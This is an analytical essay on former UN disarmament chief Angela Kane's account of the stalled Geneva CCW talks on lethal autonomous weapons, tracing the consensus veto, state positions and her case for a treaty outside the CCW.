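# Angela Kane on the stalled UN talks on autonomous weapons and the case for a binding treaty

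## Angela Kane and the start of the Geneva talks, 2013 to 2016

Angela Kane, a German diplomat, was the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, its most senior arms-control official, from March 2012 to May 2015, according to *Ms Angela Kane*, a profile by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). She joined the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) as a senior fellow in October 2015, according to VCDNP's *Angela Kane*. In 2016 she became vice president of the International Institute for Peace, also in Vienna, and in 2021 and 2022 she held a fellowship at the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington. As a UN official she helped start the international talks on autonomous weapons, and she left office a few weeks after the second of three exploratory meetings. Nearly everything she has published about why the talks went slowly dates from after she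 left.

### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Christof Heyns, a South African who was then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, used almost the same definition in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). He pointed out that both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban, had endorsed this wording, so the core idea was not much in dispute.

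Heyns distinguished autonomous machines from automatic ones, such as household appliances, which work only in a structured and predictable setting. He also described a scale of human involvement. A drone whose operator decides when to fire has a human "in the loop". If a weapon selects its own targets but a supervisor can override it, the human is "on the loop". Heyns doubted that this supervision would mean much in practice. The machine may decide in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor cannot access, and the human would then effectively be out of the loop.

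### How the CCW works

The talks have taken place in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention contains general provisions, and the protocols attached to it contain the rules on particular weapons. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and a state can belong to the convention without accepting every protocol. In December 2016 the CCW had 123 parties, of which 91 had joined the protocol on explosive remnants.

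This makes it fairly easy, in principle, to deal with a new weapon, because states can add a protocol without changing the rest of the treaty. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, her fullest account of the early talks, Kane (2018) named that flexibility as one reason for discussing autonomous weapons under the treaty.

The other feature she named was the consensus rule, which lets any participating state block a CCW decision by objecting. Unlike a unanimous vote, consensus does not require every state to vote in favour, so a state with doubts can stay silent. In the UN General Assembly and its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, resolutions pass by majority vote. Kane wrote that the consensus rule was "clearly important" to the states that preferred the CCW, and opponents of a treaty would later rely on it.

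In a 2022 letter that the magazine Issues published as *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, Kane mistakenly called the CCW one of the Geneva Conventions. Those are the four treaties of 1949 that protect the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians. The CCW is a separate agreement whose members usually meet in Geneva.

### From a human rights report to a disarmament forum

Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council in the spring of 2013. He raised doubts about whether autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war and about who would answer for an unlawful killing. He also asked whether a machine should decide to kill anyone, even an enemy soldier. He treated this question of principle as overriding, because if the answer was no, no level of technical performance could make the weapons acceptable. He was more cautious about the law, and conceded that the machines might comply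 with it in some circumstances, especially when used alongside human soldiers.

Heyns also thought that 2013 might be the best time there would be to regulate the weapons. He argued that before a weapon exists, governments know too little to regulate it well, but once it exists, the people who profit from it can block regulation. He asked states to adopt national moratoria on activities including testing, producing, transferring and using the weapons. He also asked the UN's human rights chief to convene a panel of experts from law, robotics, the military, philosophy and other fields, which would publish its findings within a year.

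The Council discussed the report on 30 May 2013. According to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, an account by the campaign group Article 36, this was the first time states had debated such weapons in an international forum. Kane first spoke publicly on the subject at that debate. In July she published a newspaper article, *Killer Robots and the Rule of Law*, comparing slow-moving law to a tortoise and weapons technology to a hare. She suggested taking the matter up in the UN's disarmament forums and the General Assembly.

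On the Carnegie Council's podcast *Is AI Upending Geopolitics?* (2022), Kane recalled that she came to the subject more or less by chance, when Heyns visited her, gave her a copy of his report and briefed her on it. She had not thought about the issue before, least of all as a question of human rights. Because ambassadors do not read every UN report, she tried to interest them in it herself. She said in 2018 that she had wanted to move the discussion from the Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights, to the First Committee, where she felt it belonged. Sixteen countries then spoke there in support of action under the CCW.

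Kane's accounts differ on which report by Heyns was involved. In the 2018 paper she describes, and cites in a footnote, his report on armed drones, which he submitted to the General Assembly in September 2013. In the 2022 letter and podcast, it is his report on autonomous robotics. The later version fits the dates better, because Kane was already speaking about autonomous weapons in May, months before the drone report came out. But the drone report would explain why the Third Committee is part of the story, since the robotics report had gone to the Human Rights Council in Geneva. She has probably confused the two reports.

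It is hard to establish how much of the result was her doing. *UN's Angela Kane on killer robots*, a March 2015 tribute from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, credited her with leading efforts to address the issue, but the campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, and it was thanking an ally. *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, published by UNODA, the disarmament office that Kane used to run, links the decision to start talks to Heyns's report and has no entry for her. She seems to have brought the subject from human rights specialists to arms-control diplomats, while others did the formal work.

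### Why blinding lasers made the CCW look right

Kane has said several times that the subject needed a "home". On the podcast she said that autonomous weapons were then too small a topic for the General Assembly, a more doubtful view of that body than in her 2013 article. The CCW looked better mainly because of its fourth protocol, in which states outlawed lasers designed to blind people before anyone had fully developed them. In her letter to Issues, Kane wrote with some hindsight that the convention was "a perfect fit, everyone thought".

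The ban on blinding lasers was an attractive precedent because it came before the weapon, the same states had adopted it under the same rules, and it appeared to have worked. At the end of 2016, the CCW's members could still welcome the fact that nobody had confirmed any use of a blinding laser. Costa Rica openly made the comparison in April 2016, saying that states should prohibit autonomous weapons before anyone built them, as they had done with the lasers.

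But the protocol on blinding lasers was a weaker precedent than it seemed. A short protocol can define a blinding laser, which is one kind of device with one purpose, whereas autonomy is a property that designers can give to many different weapons. Heyns had already warned that autonomous weapons would be harder to restrict because they combine several technologies, many of which have other uses. He also reported expert arguments for regulating intent or use instead of the technology. The laser protocol was also the best case in a mixed record. In *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Wareham (2016) recalled that CCW states had failed to deal effectively with anti-personnel mines in 1996 and with cluster munitions in 2006. Both times, frustrated governments made a treaty outside the CCW.

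On 11 November 2013 the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who was chairing that year's work, proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) reports that the states extended it to four days and adopted the plan on 15 November. All 117 states then in the convention agreed, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, as Just Security reported in *Major New Step Forward For International Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The mandate was to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. It included no moratorium or panel with a deadline and committed states only to a discussion, which probably helps explain why none objected.

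### The informal meetings of 2014, 2015 and 2016

Simon-Michel chaired the first meeting, from 13 to 16 May 2014. The 87 states present were a record attendance, according to UN Geneva (2014). But Kane writes that few governments had a national policy, and that many of the less technologically advanced ones came with questions. Scientists, academics and campaigners briefed the diplomats on the law, ethics, military uses and "meaningful human control", which many participants said they wanted to preserve. The states accepted that existing law applied to new weapons but could not agree whether it already made autonomous weapons illegal. They also did not agree on what counted as an autonomous weapon. France and the United States thought it too early to write a definition, according to the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

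Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the second meeting, in April 2015, which ninety states attended. By the end, 58 had given their views, mostly in support of further talks. Kane found it telling that no state said it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom said they had no plans ever to acquire them, while Israel and the United States explicitly kept the option open. About a dozen states wanted to move on to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a more formal body.

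Kane thought highly of this meeting, especially Biontino's preparation, which included wide consultations and a paper setting out the issues in advance. But she recalled in her letter that a speaker from the British AI company DeepMind got a 30-minute slot in this series of meetings and concluded that the trip had not been worth it.

By April 2016, when Biontino chaired the third meeting, Kane had been out of office for almost a year. Attendance rose again, to 94 states. Her attendance figures match those of the campaign, whose reports she recommends to her readers, so the two are not independent counts. She compared the 90 states that attended in 2015 with 125 parties to the CCW, but the convention had only 123 parties even at the end of 2016, and the attendance totals include states that were not parties. Of the 94 states in 2016, Wareham counted 82 parties, one state that had signed without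 ratifying, and 11 that had done neither.

States' positions were clearer by now. Kane reports that 14 states called for a pre-emptive ban. That total includes some that had done so earlier, beginning with Pakistan, and five that joined them at this meeting (Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua). None of the 14 was a permanent member of the Security Council, and three (Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe) were not parties to the CCW. The United States argued for more autonomy, which it expected to make weapons more precise and spare civilians, and Israel argued similarly. Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey considered existing law sufficient. China and Russia mostly commented on what other states had said.

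Participants generally agreed that the weapons did not exist yet. Supporters of a ban saw this as the reason to act, following the example of the ban on blinding lasers. Switzerland wanted to examine how such weapons would comply with the law and thought it was too early to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable systems. Participants also disagreed about how to describe the human role. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control", and the meeting settled on "appropriate human involvement", which Wareham called awkward.

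### The decision to create a Group of Governmental Experts

Unlike the first two meetings, the third had a mandate to agree, by consensus, on recommendations to the CCW's Review Conference, which meets about every five years and can set new mandates. The participants recommended an "open-ended" GGE, meaning one that any state may join. Most states expressed support for the idea and none spoke against it. The campaign also wanted the group, because a formal body would raise the expectation of a concrete result, but it found the proposed task unambitious. The group would "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" rather than negotiate a treaty.

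Kane's view of this step changed. In 2018 she called the new power to make recommendations "quite an important next step". Four years later, on the Carnegie Council podcast, she described the move to a GGE as the point where things went wrong. Until 2016, she said, there had been a meeting of minds. Then commercial and military interest in the weapons grew, the format changed, and from then on a single state could hold up a report over one word.

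The contemporary record supports only part of this. The consensus rule applied from the beginning, since even the November 2013 decision to hold talks required consensus. CCW states had also been using GGEs for two decades, on mines and cluster munitions among other subjects. But the status of the reports did change. After each informal meeting, the chair wrote a report on his own responsibility, and no government had to approve it. A GGE has to adopt its report by consensus, a requirement spelled out in a later mandate that the United Nations (2025) reprinted. Kane was right that this gave every state a veto over the text. But the states that wanted a ban had also asked for the GGE, and it is hard to see how they could have got a treaty out of informal meetings.

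The Fifth Review Conference made the decision in Geneva on 16 December 2016, with Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan presiding. It gave the new group ten days of meetings in 2017, twice as many as the informal meetings had been given each year, though many states had hoped for about six weeks over two years. Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India was to chair the group. Its first session would open on 24 April 2017 if the money was in place by 1 March.

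## Why the talks moved slowly: Kane's account, 2016 to 2018

Kane was worried about the pace of the talks before the GGE existed. On 21 January 2016 she joined a panel on robots and war at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Independent's *Delegates at Davos held a meeting* lists Roger Carr, then chair of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the other speakers. "It may be too late," Kane told the audience, as Sailhan (2016) reported in *Stop killer robots before it is too late, scientists tell Davos forum*. She said that many countries' representatives did not understand what was involved, and that only a few advanced countries were developing the technology.

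Kane also said that the talks had made little progress since 2014 and that the weapons had no accepted definition, according to The Next Web's *40 countries are working on killer robots* (2016). The figure of 40 countries came from Carr. No state had admitted in Geneva the year before to pursuing fully autonomous weapons, so either Carr counted very loosely or some governments were not candid.

*The Debate Around Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kane, 2016) was calmer. The essay first appeared on the website The Cipher Brief, and VCDNP reposted it in November. Kane wrote that killer robots did not exist yet. In the full text, which PassBlue also ran as *Autonomous Weapons*, she reported that states had not even identified the elements of a definition, and that some thought it too early to try. She wanted "precautionary measures" as soon as possible but did not specify any. She also insisted that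 any new negotiating body include industry, which she considered ahead of governments on the ethics.

By May 2018, when Kane presented her paper on autonomous weapons at an ethics conference in New York, the GGE had met twice. She now had more explanations for the slow progress.

### Money, attendance and expertise

The simplest explanation was that in 2017 too many CCW states were behind on the assessed contributions that pay for meeting rooms and interpreters. The GGE should have opened in April. The official schedule, reprinted by the United Nations (2017), included a fallback week in August, but the CCW's president that year, Matthew Rowland of the United Kingdom, cancelled that as well. Kane named Brazil as apparently the main culprit, and Wareham reported that it had paid nothing since 2010 and owed most of the debt. Campaigners called 2017 a "lost year", though Brazil paid later in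 the year and the GGE met from 13 to 17 November, about a year and a half after the last informal meeting and with only five of its ten planned days left.

This delay had little to do with the dispute over a treaty. Brazil, which did most to hold up the talks in 2017, came out in favour of a ban at the November meeting and said there was "enough critical mass" to develop a legally binding instrument. Cost was still a problem afterwards, and was the main reason few states asked for more than two weeks of meetings in 2018. In December the CCW's officeholders announced that they would move the first session from April to February, but three weeks later, after checking rooms and finances, the GGE's chair moved it back to April.

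Kane also pointed to falling attendance, from 94 states in 2016 to 84 at the first GGE meeting and 82 in April 2018. Wareham counted 86 and 84 at the last two meetings. On either count, the drop of about ten states probably did not slow the talks, since consensus is no harder to reach with fewer delegations. Attendance rose again to 88 states in August 2018, according to *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN and belongs to the campaign for a ban.

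Kane's more serious complaint was that few AI specialists attended in April 2018, and that those who did lacked the standing of earlier speakers. In August 2017, 116 robotics and AI pioneers had offered the CCW's members technical advice in an open letter, and as far as she knew nobody had accepted. The April panel of five experts seemed to her to mirror the five permanent members of the Security Council. She was nearly right. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists professors from universities in Hong Kong, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Belgium, but none from France. Kane called them "official participants", though they were academics.

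ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation that observed the August session, also thought that the technology sector was under-represented. By contrast, a Human Rights Watch speaker asked in November 2017 when the CCW would move on from being a "talk shop or graduate seminar", and said that a GGE was for governments to deliberate, not to question academics. That meeting had included four expert panels in five days. More scientists would have helped if governments disagreed because they did not understand the technology, but more panels would mostly have used up time if governments understood it well enough and wanted different things.

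Kane thought that lack of understanding was a large part of the problem. She wrote that many delegates did not have the legal and scientific background to argue forcefully, and she had made much the same complaint at Davos. Some states have no mission in Geneva, and many missions have only a few staff besides the ambassador. Her explanation is plausible, but a lack of expertise would have affected small states most, and many of those wanted a treaty. It may have made supporters less persuasive, but it does not explain the opposition of the United States and Russia, which had enough lawyers and engineers.

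### The chair and his defence

Amandeep Singh Gill of India became chair after the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, argued that it was their turn after two Western European chairs. Kane thought he had a "rather robust mandate" but did too little with it. His discussion paper for the first meeting listed questions but was "essentially unambitious". His summary of the April 2018 meeting covered the five panellists at length but the delegations only sparsely. Kane reported from her own consultations that some thought he was moving too cautiously and was "in a holding pattern", though she did not say which states she had talked to.

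Gill answered, in an interview with SIPRI that Kane quotes, that states could not examine solutions until they had the diagnosis right. In his introduction to a collection of papers by UNODA (2017), he wrote that states would first establish the facts about the technology and its military uses and agree on what terms such as "meaningful human control" meant. They could explore policy "in the next stage".

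A year later, in an article for the United Nations (2018), he argued that making policy in multilateral forums requires a patient search for common ground. He also defended the summaries that Kane disliked. They let him record the full range of opinion without delaying the shorter agreed conclusions.

In 2018 delegations disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon. Some used much the same definition as Heyns, which would cover some weapons already in service. Others meant a machine capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction", which nobody had. A government that adopts the second definition can say that there is nothing yet to regulate. Kane noted that a House of Lords committee had criticised the British government for using a futuristic definition that differed from those of other countries.

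But that example also shows the weakness of Gill's approach. States were choosing definitions partly for their consequences, so further study of the technology would not settle the disagreement. Some delegations in Geneva argued that policy should drive the definitions, not the other way round.

Kane predicted that the choice of the next chair would be "crucial". In 2019 Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia took over, and he added three days of informal sessions to the official programme. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that states still disagreed about whether they needed any new rules. Their continued disagreement suggests that Kane put too much weight on the chair, although this is only one case and Gjorgjinski had less official time than Gill.

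### Who opposed a treaty, and why

At the November 2017 meeting, Kane recorded 21 states in favour of a ban, and Uganda became the 22nd later that week. Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed it. France and Germany considered a ban premature because the weapons did not yet exist. They proposed a non-binding political declaration and a code of conduct, to be agreed in 2018. Several non-aligned countries criticised this position, which seemed weak given the earlier ban on blinding lasers.

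By April 2018 the campaign listed 26 states as supporters of a ban, and Kane wrote that five states explicitly rejected negotiations. She did not name them, but Wareham identified them as France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In August the five states that opposed any new measure were Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Only Israel, Russia and the United States were among the opponents both times. Under the consensus rule, any one of them could have blocked an agreement.

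In November 2017 China opposed any action at that stage. On the last day of the April 2018 meeting, it said it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the campaign added China to its list of ban supporters, with an asterisk. When campaigners asked for details, the Chinese delegation said the ban should not cover development or production. A country could therefore join such a ban and still have the weapons ready if it later decided to use them. Seminar's *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons* quotes the analyst Elsa Kania, who thought China's commitment "unlikely to stop Beijing from building its own".

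Campaigners' frequent claim that a majority of states wanted a treaty was true only if one counted group statements by the Non-Aligned Movement and the African states. Wareham's own list had at least 32 individual states in favour of new law and about a dozen against. Most CCW members had not committed either way. Wareham invited members of the two groups to confirm their support in national statements.

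The opponents' main public argument was that it was too early for a treaty. The United States and the United Kingdom said so in November 2017, while Israel urged caution, citing the weapons' "futuristic nature" and the differences of opinion about them. On 29 August 2018 Joshua Dorosin, a deputy legal adviser at the US State Department, told the GGE that it was "premature" to negotiate a treaty, a political declaration, a code of conduct or anything similar. *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (Klare 2018) quotes the statement.

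Opponents had other arguments too. The United States submitted a paper on the technology's humanitarian benefits, and in 2019 it and Russia argued that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the laws of war, for example by making attacks more precise. Russia also wanted the GGE to discuss future weapons with advanced AI rather than the highly automated systems that armies already had. The United Kingdom argued that existing law was enough.

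Klare's less flattering explanation for the American position is that many senior US officials believed the country needed to lead in AI and robotics to prevail over China and Russia. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had told the Senate that April that "long-term strategic competition, not terrorism" was now the priority. The argument that nobody knew enough yet to write binding rules does seem incomplete, because the United States also rejected a political declaration, which binds nobody and which states can revise later. Klare's explanation fits France much less well, since France had proposed the declaration.

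### Consensus and the choice of forum

The most important claim in Kane's paper is that the states that did not want negotiations would "firmly oppose" moving the subject to the General Assembly, because consensus in the CCW let them block decisions they disliked and majority voting in the Assembly would not. She wrote that a move would mean "losing control of the issue", and that memories of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states had negotiated under an Assembly mandate without the nuclear powers, were still "very raw".

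Kane accuses the treaty's opponents of something close to forum-shopping, which means choosing a body because its rules favour the outcome one wants. She does not use the term in the paper, and the opponents only had to stay in the forum they already preferred. Supporters of a treaty could move to a forum that suited them better. By October 2018, according to Klare, members of the campaign were considering routes to a ban that might lie outside the CCW.

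A motive of this kind is hard to prove, because there were other good reasons to prefer the CCW. Gill pointed out that every country with established or emerging AI capabilities belonged to it, and that the convention balances humanitarian principles against military necessity. Many supporters of new rules liked it too. In October 2017 Argentina told the First Committee that the CCW was the right framework for negotiating on these weapons, and Human Rights Watch wanted a sixth protocol by the end of 2019. But it counts against the opponents that they accepted the CCW as a suitable place to deal with the issue and then refused to let anyone negotiate there.

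Kane says a negotiating mandate was unlikely because opponents feared losing control. That fear explains why they would resist negotiations in the Assembly, but not why they would resist them within the CCW, where they could allow negotiations and still veto the final text.

The precedents of mines and cluster munitions probably explain this, since governments had already gone outside the CCW on both. A failed negotiation would have given the treaty's supporters a clear reason to leave, whereas exploratory talks could go on for years without clearly failing. Kane does not make this argument, but it would make her account more consistent.

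### What she proposed

Kane's remedies were mostly practical:

- Gill should appoint "friends of the chair", delegates who help with consultations, as Germany had done. She thought this would give more influence to states that felt his summary had not fully reflected their statements.
- The GGE should accept the scientists' offer of advice, and somebody should organise and fund meetings that brought AI researchers together with academics, industry and the military.
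- Some states might need money to attend, or to send specialists from their capitals.
- Military experts should be closely involved, since armed forces were among the largest funders and users of AI.

She also wanted better public communication and said she had always regretted the term "killer robots", although it was in the title of her 2013 article. She mentioned one suggested alternative, "Fully Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems", or FLAWS.

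Kane's proposals would not have changed the consensus rule. She argued that they were still worth trying because the Review Conference had approved the 2016 recommendations with only minor changes, so a stronger recommendation from the GGE should lead to a stronger mandate. That is reasonable, but the same few states could use their veto to weaken the recommendation itself. Her proposals could have improved the discussion and perhaps won over some undecided governments. It is much less clear that they would have changed the US or Russian position.

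### The August 2018 session and the guiding principles

Kane told the conference in May, "I think I can safely say that a negotiating mandate is very unlikely." When the GGE met again from 27 to 31 August, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument that would ensure human control over the weapons' critical functions. Talks ran eight hours over, and the states adopted their report early on 1 September. The report described four options: a treaty, a political declaration, more work on human-machine interaction and existing law, and no further legal measures. The states recommended only another ten days of discussion in 2019 on the same terms.

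Reaching Critical Will reported that Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States had blocked anything more. The United Kingdom voiced its opposition less strongly than before, but said it was not prepared to move to a negotiating mandate either. At their annual meeting in November, the CCW's members gave the group seven days for 2019 instead of the ten it had asked for.

Kane was right, although the forecast was not difficult after five states had rejected negotiations in April. The session is more useful as a rough test of her other explanations. Attendance had gone up, and the August panel included a US Army officer from West Point and a researcher from Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian software company, a small step towards the mix of experts she had asked for. The states still decided only to keep talking. One week cannot rule out that better preparation over several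 years would have helped, but in August 2018 the veto alone was enough to block negotiations.

Gill's approach did produce a list of ten "possible guiding principles", which the UN Secretary-General welcomed. In 2019 the GGE dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, and the CCW's members adopted the list that November. Under the principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states must review the legality of new weapons. The list also covers hacking, acquisition by terrorists and protecting peaceful uses of the technology. The last principle calls the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the issue, which leaves room for other forums.

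Gill called the August 2018 outcome "a plus for the multilateral ethic at a challenging moment". The United States, Russia and the supporters of a ban could at least all accept it. But the principles do not prohibit any weapon, and states affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) noted that France and Germany had presented the same text elsewhere as a political declaration, which let them argue that they had delivered the declaration they had promised.

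The eleventh principle requires human-machine interaction to ensure that the weapons comply with international law but does not mention human control. That term had appeared in earlier GGE reports, and most states were still using it. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that in 2019 the American delegation insisted on removing it as a stand-alone phrase from the final report, and that the other delegations had to give way.

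## Her case for going outside the CCW, 2020 to 2022

In the autumn of 2020, a year after the CCW's members adopted the guiding principles, Kane was impatient with the Geneva talks but still fairly hopeful about a treaty. She explained her views in a Goethe-Institut interview, *We Need the Political Will*. The interview is undated, but she mentions a UN election on 13 October and an American election that had just taken place.

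Her hope came from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which states had concluded in 2017 although the nuclear-armed states tried to stop them. When Kane spoke, the treaty needed three more states to join before it could enter into force, which happened in January 2021. She did not expect it to abolish nuclear weapons, but she thought the norm against possessing them was growing stronger. The campaign against killer robots seemed to her to be developing similarly. Thirty states had publicly objected to autonomous weapons and had worked out some wording that a treaty could use. The keenest were countries that had no such weapons and expected to be their victims.

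She worried more about time. She said the technology had "long overtaken" the effort to regulate it, and she saw little political will. Her practical advice, to train the diplomats and work with industry, was much the same as in 2018.

By the summer of 2022 Kane was much gloomier. In June she called the consensus rule "insurmountable" on the Carnegie Council podcast and said that a treaty was further away than it had been nine years earlier. That summer she also wrote a letter to Issues in reply to Stuart Russell's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay on his years of lobbying diplomats. She wrote that more years of debate might not produce a result, but that public pressure and advocacy might.

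Her claim that a treaty was further away is only partly right. Hardly any government had a policy on autonomous weapons in 2013, whereas Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) counted more than 70 states that wanted a treaty. Kane's letter gives "over 30", but she was counting supporters of a total ban, while Human Rights Watch also included states that wanted to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

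In 2016 participants in the talks generally agreed that autonomous weapons did not exist. But six years later Russell wrote that armed forces were already using them, and cited a UN report on Turkish-made Kargu drones in Libya in 2020. If he was right, states could no longer ban the weapons before anyone had them, as they had done with blinding lasers.

### The Review Conference of December 2021

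Between the interview and the podcast, the CCW held its Sixth Review Conference. The preparations included some of what Kane had found missing in 2018. The GGE met for 20 days in 2021, more than in any earlier year, as Laura Bruun writes in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. The chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, was also more ambitious than Gill. He proposed that the conference adopt a political declaration and give the GGE a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems".

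Support for his position was growing. More delegations now favoured a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the others. That May, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had followed the talks from the start, backed binding rules.

The GGE still failed to agree. India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration went too far, while Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico did not want one that merely repeated the guiding principles. The United States also objected that the word "instrument" suggested a treaty. Russia rejected the plan and wanted to renew the old mandate. Bruun reports that many delegations saw Russia as a significant obstacle. Stop Killer Robots, in *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), also blamed the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The group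 agreed on only a few paragraphs and recommended no mandate. Most of Pecsteen's text was kept only as a chair's summary, which carries less weight.

The Review Conference met the following week, from 13 to 17 December, and adopted a compromise mandate for the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". According to UNODA, the group could use the CCW's existing protocols as an example, so the mandate did not rule out a treaty, but it did not require negotiations on one. The group got ten days for 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. UNA-UK concluded that a process outside the CCW now looked like the only way forward.

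Kane wrote in her letter that 23 states issued a statement after a meeting in December 2021 failed to reach agreement. She quoted it as saying that the talks had to produce a substantive outcome "in order for the CCW to remain a viable forum". She seems to have combined two documents. The joint statement that Switzerland (2021) delivered on the last day of the conference came from 16 states. Another group, of 23 states, submitted a joint paper to the GGE in March, which Switzerland (2022) introduced. Kane was probably quoting from that paper. Only eight states belonged to both groups.

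The December statement is in some ways better evidence for her argument. The 16 states said that governments should not abuse the consensus practice and should invoke it "responsibly and seldom". They included Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway, as well as Switzerland, which according to Bruun did not support a legally binding instrument at the time. Frustration with the veto had therefore spread well beyond the states that wanted a ban. But the 16 also acknowledged that agreement on which weapons to regulate, and how, had "not necessarily emerged yet". Majority voting would have removed the veto, but a majority would still have had to agree on those questions.

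### When the veto began

In the interview, the podcast and the letter, Kane traces the veto to the creation of the GGE. But the veto already existed because the CCW itself works by consensus, as Kane had written in 2018. The GGE only extended it to the wording of reports, which chairs had previously issued in a personal capacity. She probably remembered the change in atmosphere accurately but attributed it to a new rule. In the interview, she also wrongly describes the GGE as open to fewer states than the earlier meetings.

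The mistake matters because the remedy depends on where the veto came from. If the GGE had created the veto, states could remove it by returning to informal meetings.

They tried something like this in March 2022, though not by choice. Russia refused to adopt the agenda because it said its representatives could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of the sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine. Two of the five days were spent on procedure, and the other three were held informally and behind closed doors. Human Rights Watch reports that the states could then discuss the substance, but that the sessions had no procedural standing. An informal format avoids the veto only because states make no decisions in it. Kane's 2018 account, which treats the veto as part of the CCW itself, therefore makes a stronger case for leaving than her 2022 account.

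The July session went little better. Russia reopened the argument about March, and with India it tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft report. The group recommended renewing its mandate unchanged but could not agree whether to meet for 10 or 20 days in 2023. This outcome was consistent with the doubt Kane had expressed in her letter that the plea for urgency would have any effect in 2022.

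### Two routes to a treaty

On the podcast, Kane described two ways around the CCW. States could push a treaty through the General Assembly, as they had with the TPNW, or negotiate one outside the UN system, as they had with the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. She did not say which she preferred and gave little detail about either. *An Agenda for Action*, which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, explains how both processes worked.

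The Assembly route took years of preparation. In 2013 and 2014 Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, and 127 states signed a pledge at the last of them. In 2015 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also works by consensus, failed to agree on a final declaration at their review conference. The Assembly then set up a working group, with 138 states in favour. The group recommended negotiating a treaty, and in 2016 the Assembly voted to convene a conference, with 123 states in favour. Negotiators met in New York for one week in March 2017 and three weeks in June and July. They could adopt the text by a two-thirds majority, so they did not need the agreement of the Netherlands, whose objection would have been enough to stop the treaty under the CCW's rules.

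Governments negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty without a UN mandate. After the CCW produced only a weak protocol on mines, 75 states that supported a ban met in Ottawa in October 1996. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Canada and a core group of other governments led the process through meetings in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels. Only states that signed a declaration committing them to conclude a treaty that year could take full part in the final negotiations in Oslo. Other states could observe. The rules again provided for a two-thirds vote, but nobody had to call one. The negotiators adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997, and 121 states signed it in December.

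Norway used the same method for cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008, and that treaty took 15 months. Human Rights Watch attributes the speed of all three processes to a shared purpose, voting, firm deadlines and wide participation. The shared purpose probably mattered most. In the two independent processes, organisers accepted governments as full negotiators only if they had already accepted the goal, while the nuclear-armed states chose to stay away from the TPNW talks. This made agreement much easier, but it also did much to determine which states would be missing from each treaty.

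The Assembly gives a treaty the UN's authority and lets every member state attend, but at the TPNW talks non-governmental organisations could not enter the meetings that settled the final text. An independent process lets them in, but it needs a government willing to lead it, as Canada and Norway were. All three of Human Rights Watch's cases ended in a treaty, so they cannot show how often such attempts fail.

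### The "Gordian Knot"

Kane herself raised the main objection to negotiating outside the UN, which is that countries with a significant stake in having or selling the weapons do not join. She wanted possessors, sellers and buyers all to take part, but she called the problem a "Gordian Knot" and admitted that she did not know how to solve it. She said a treaty could give its supporters the moral high ground, but "if it is not effective, there is no point in having it."

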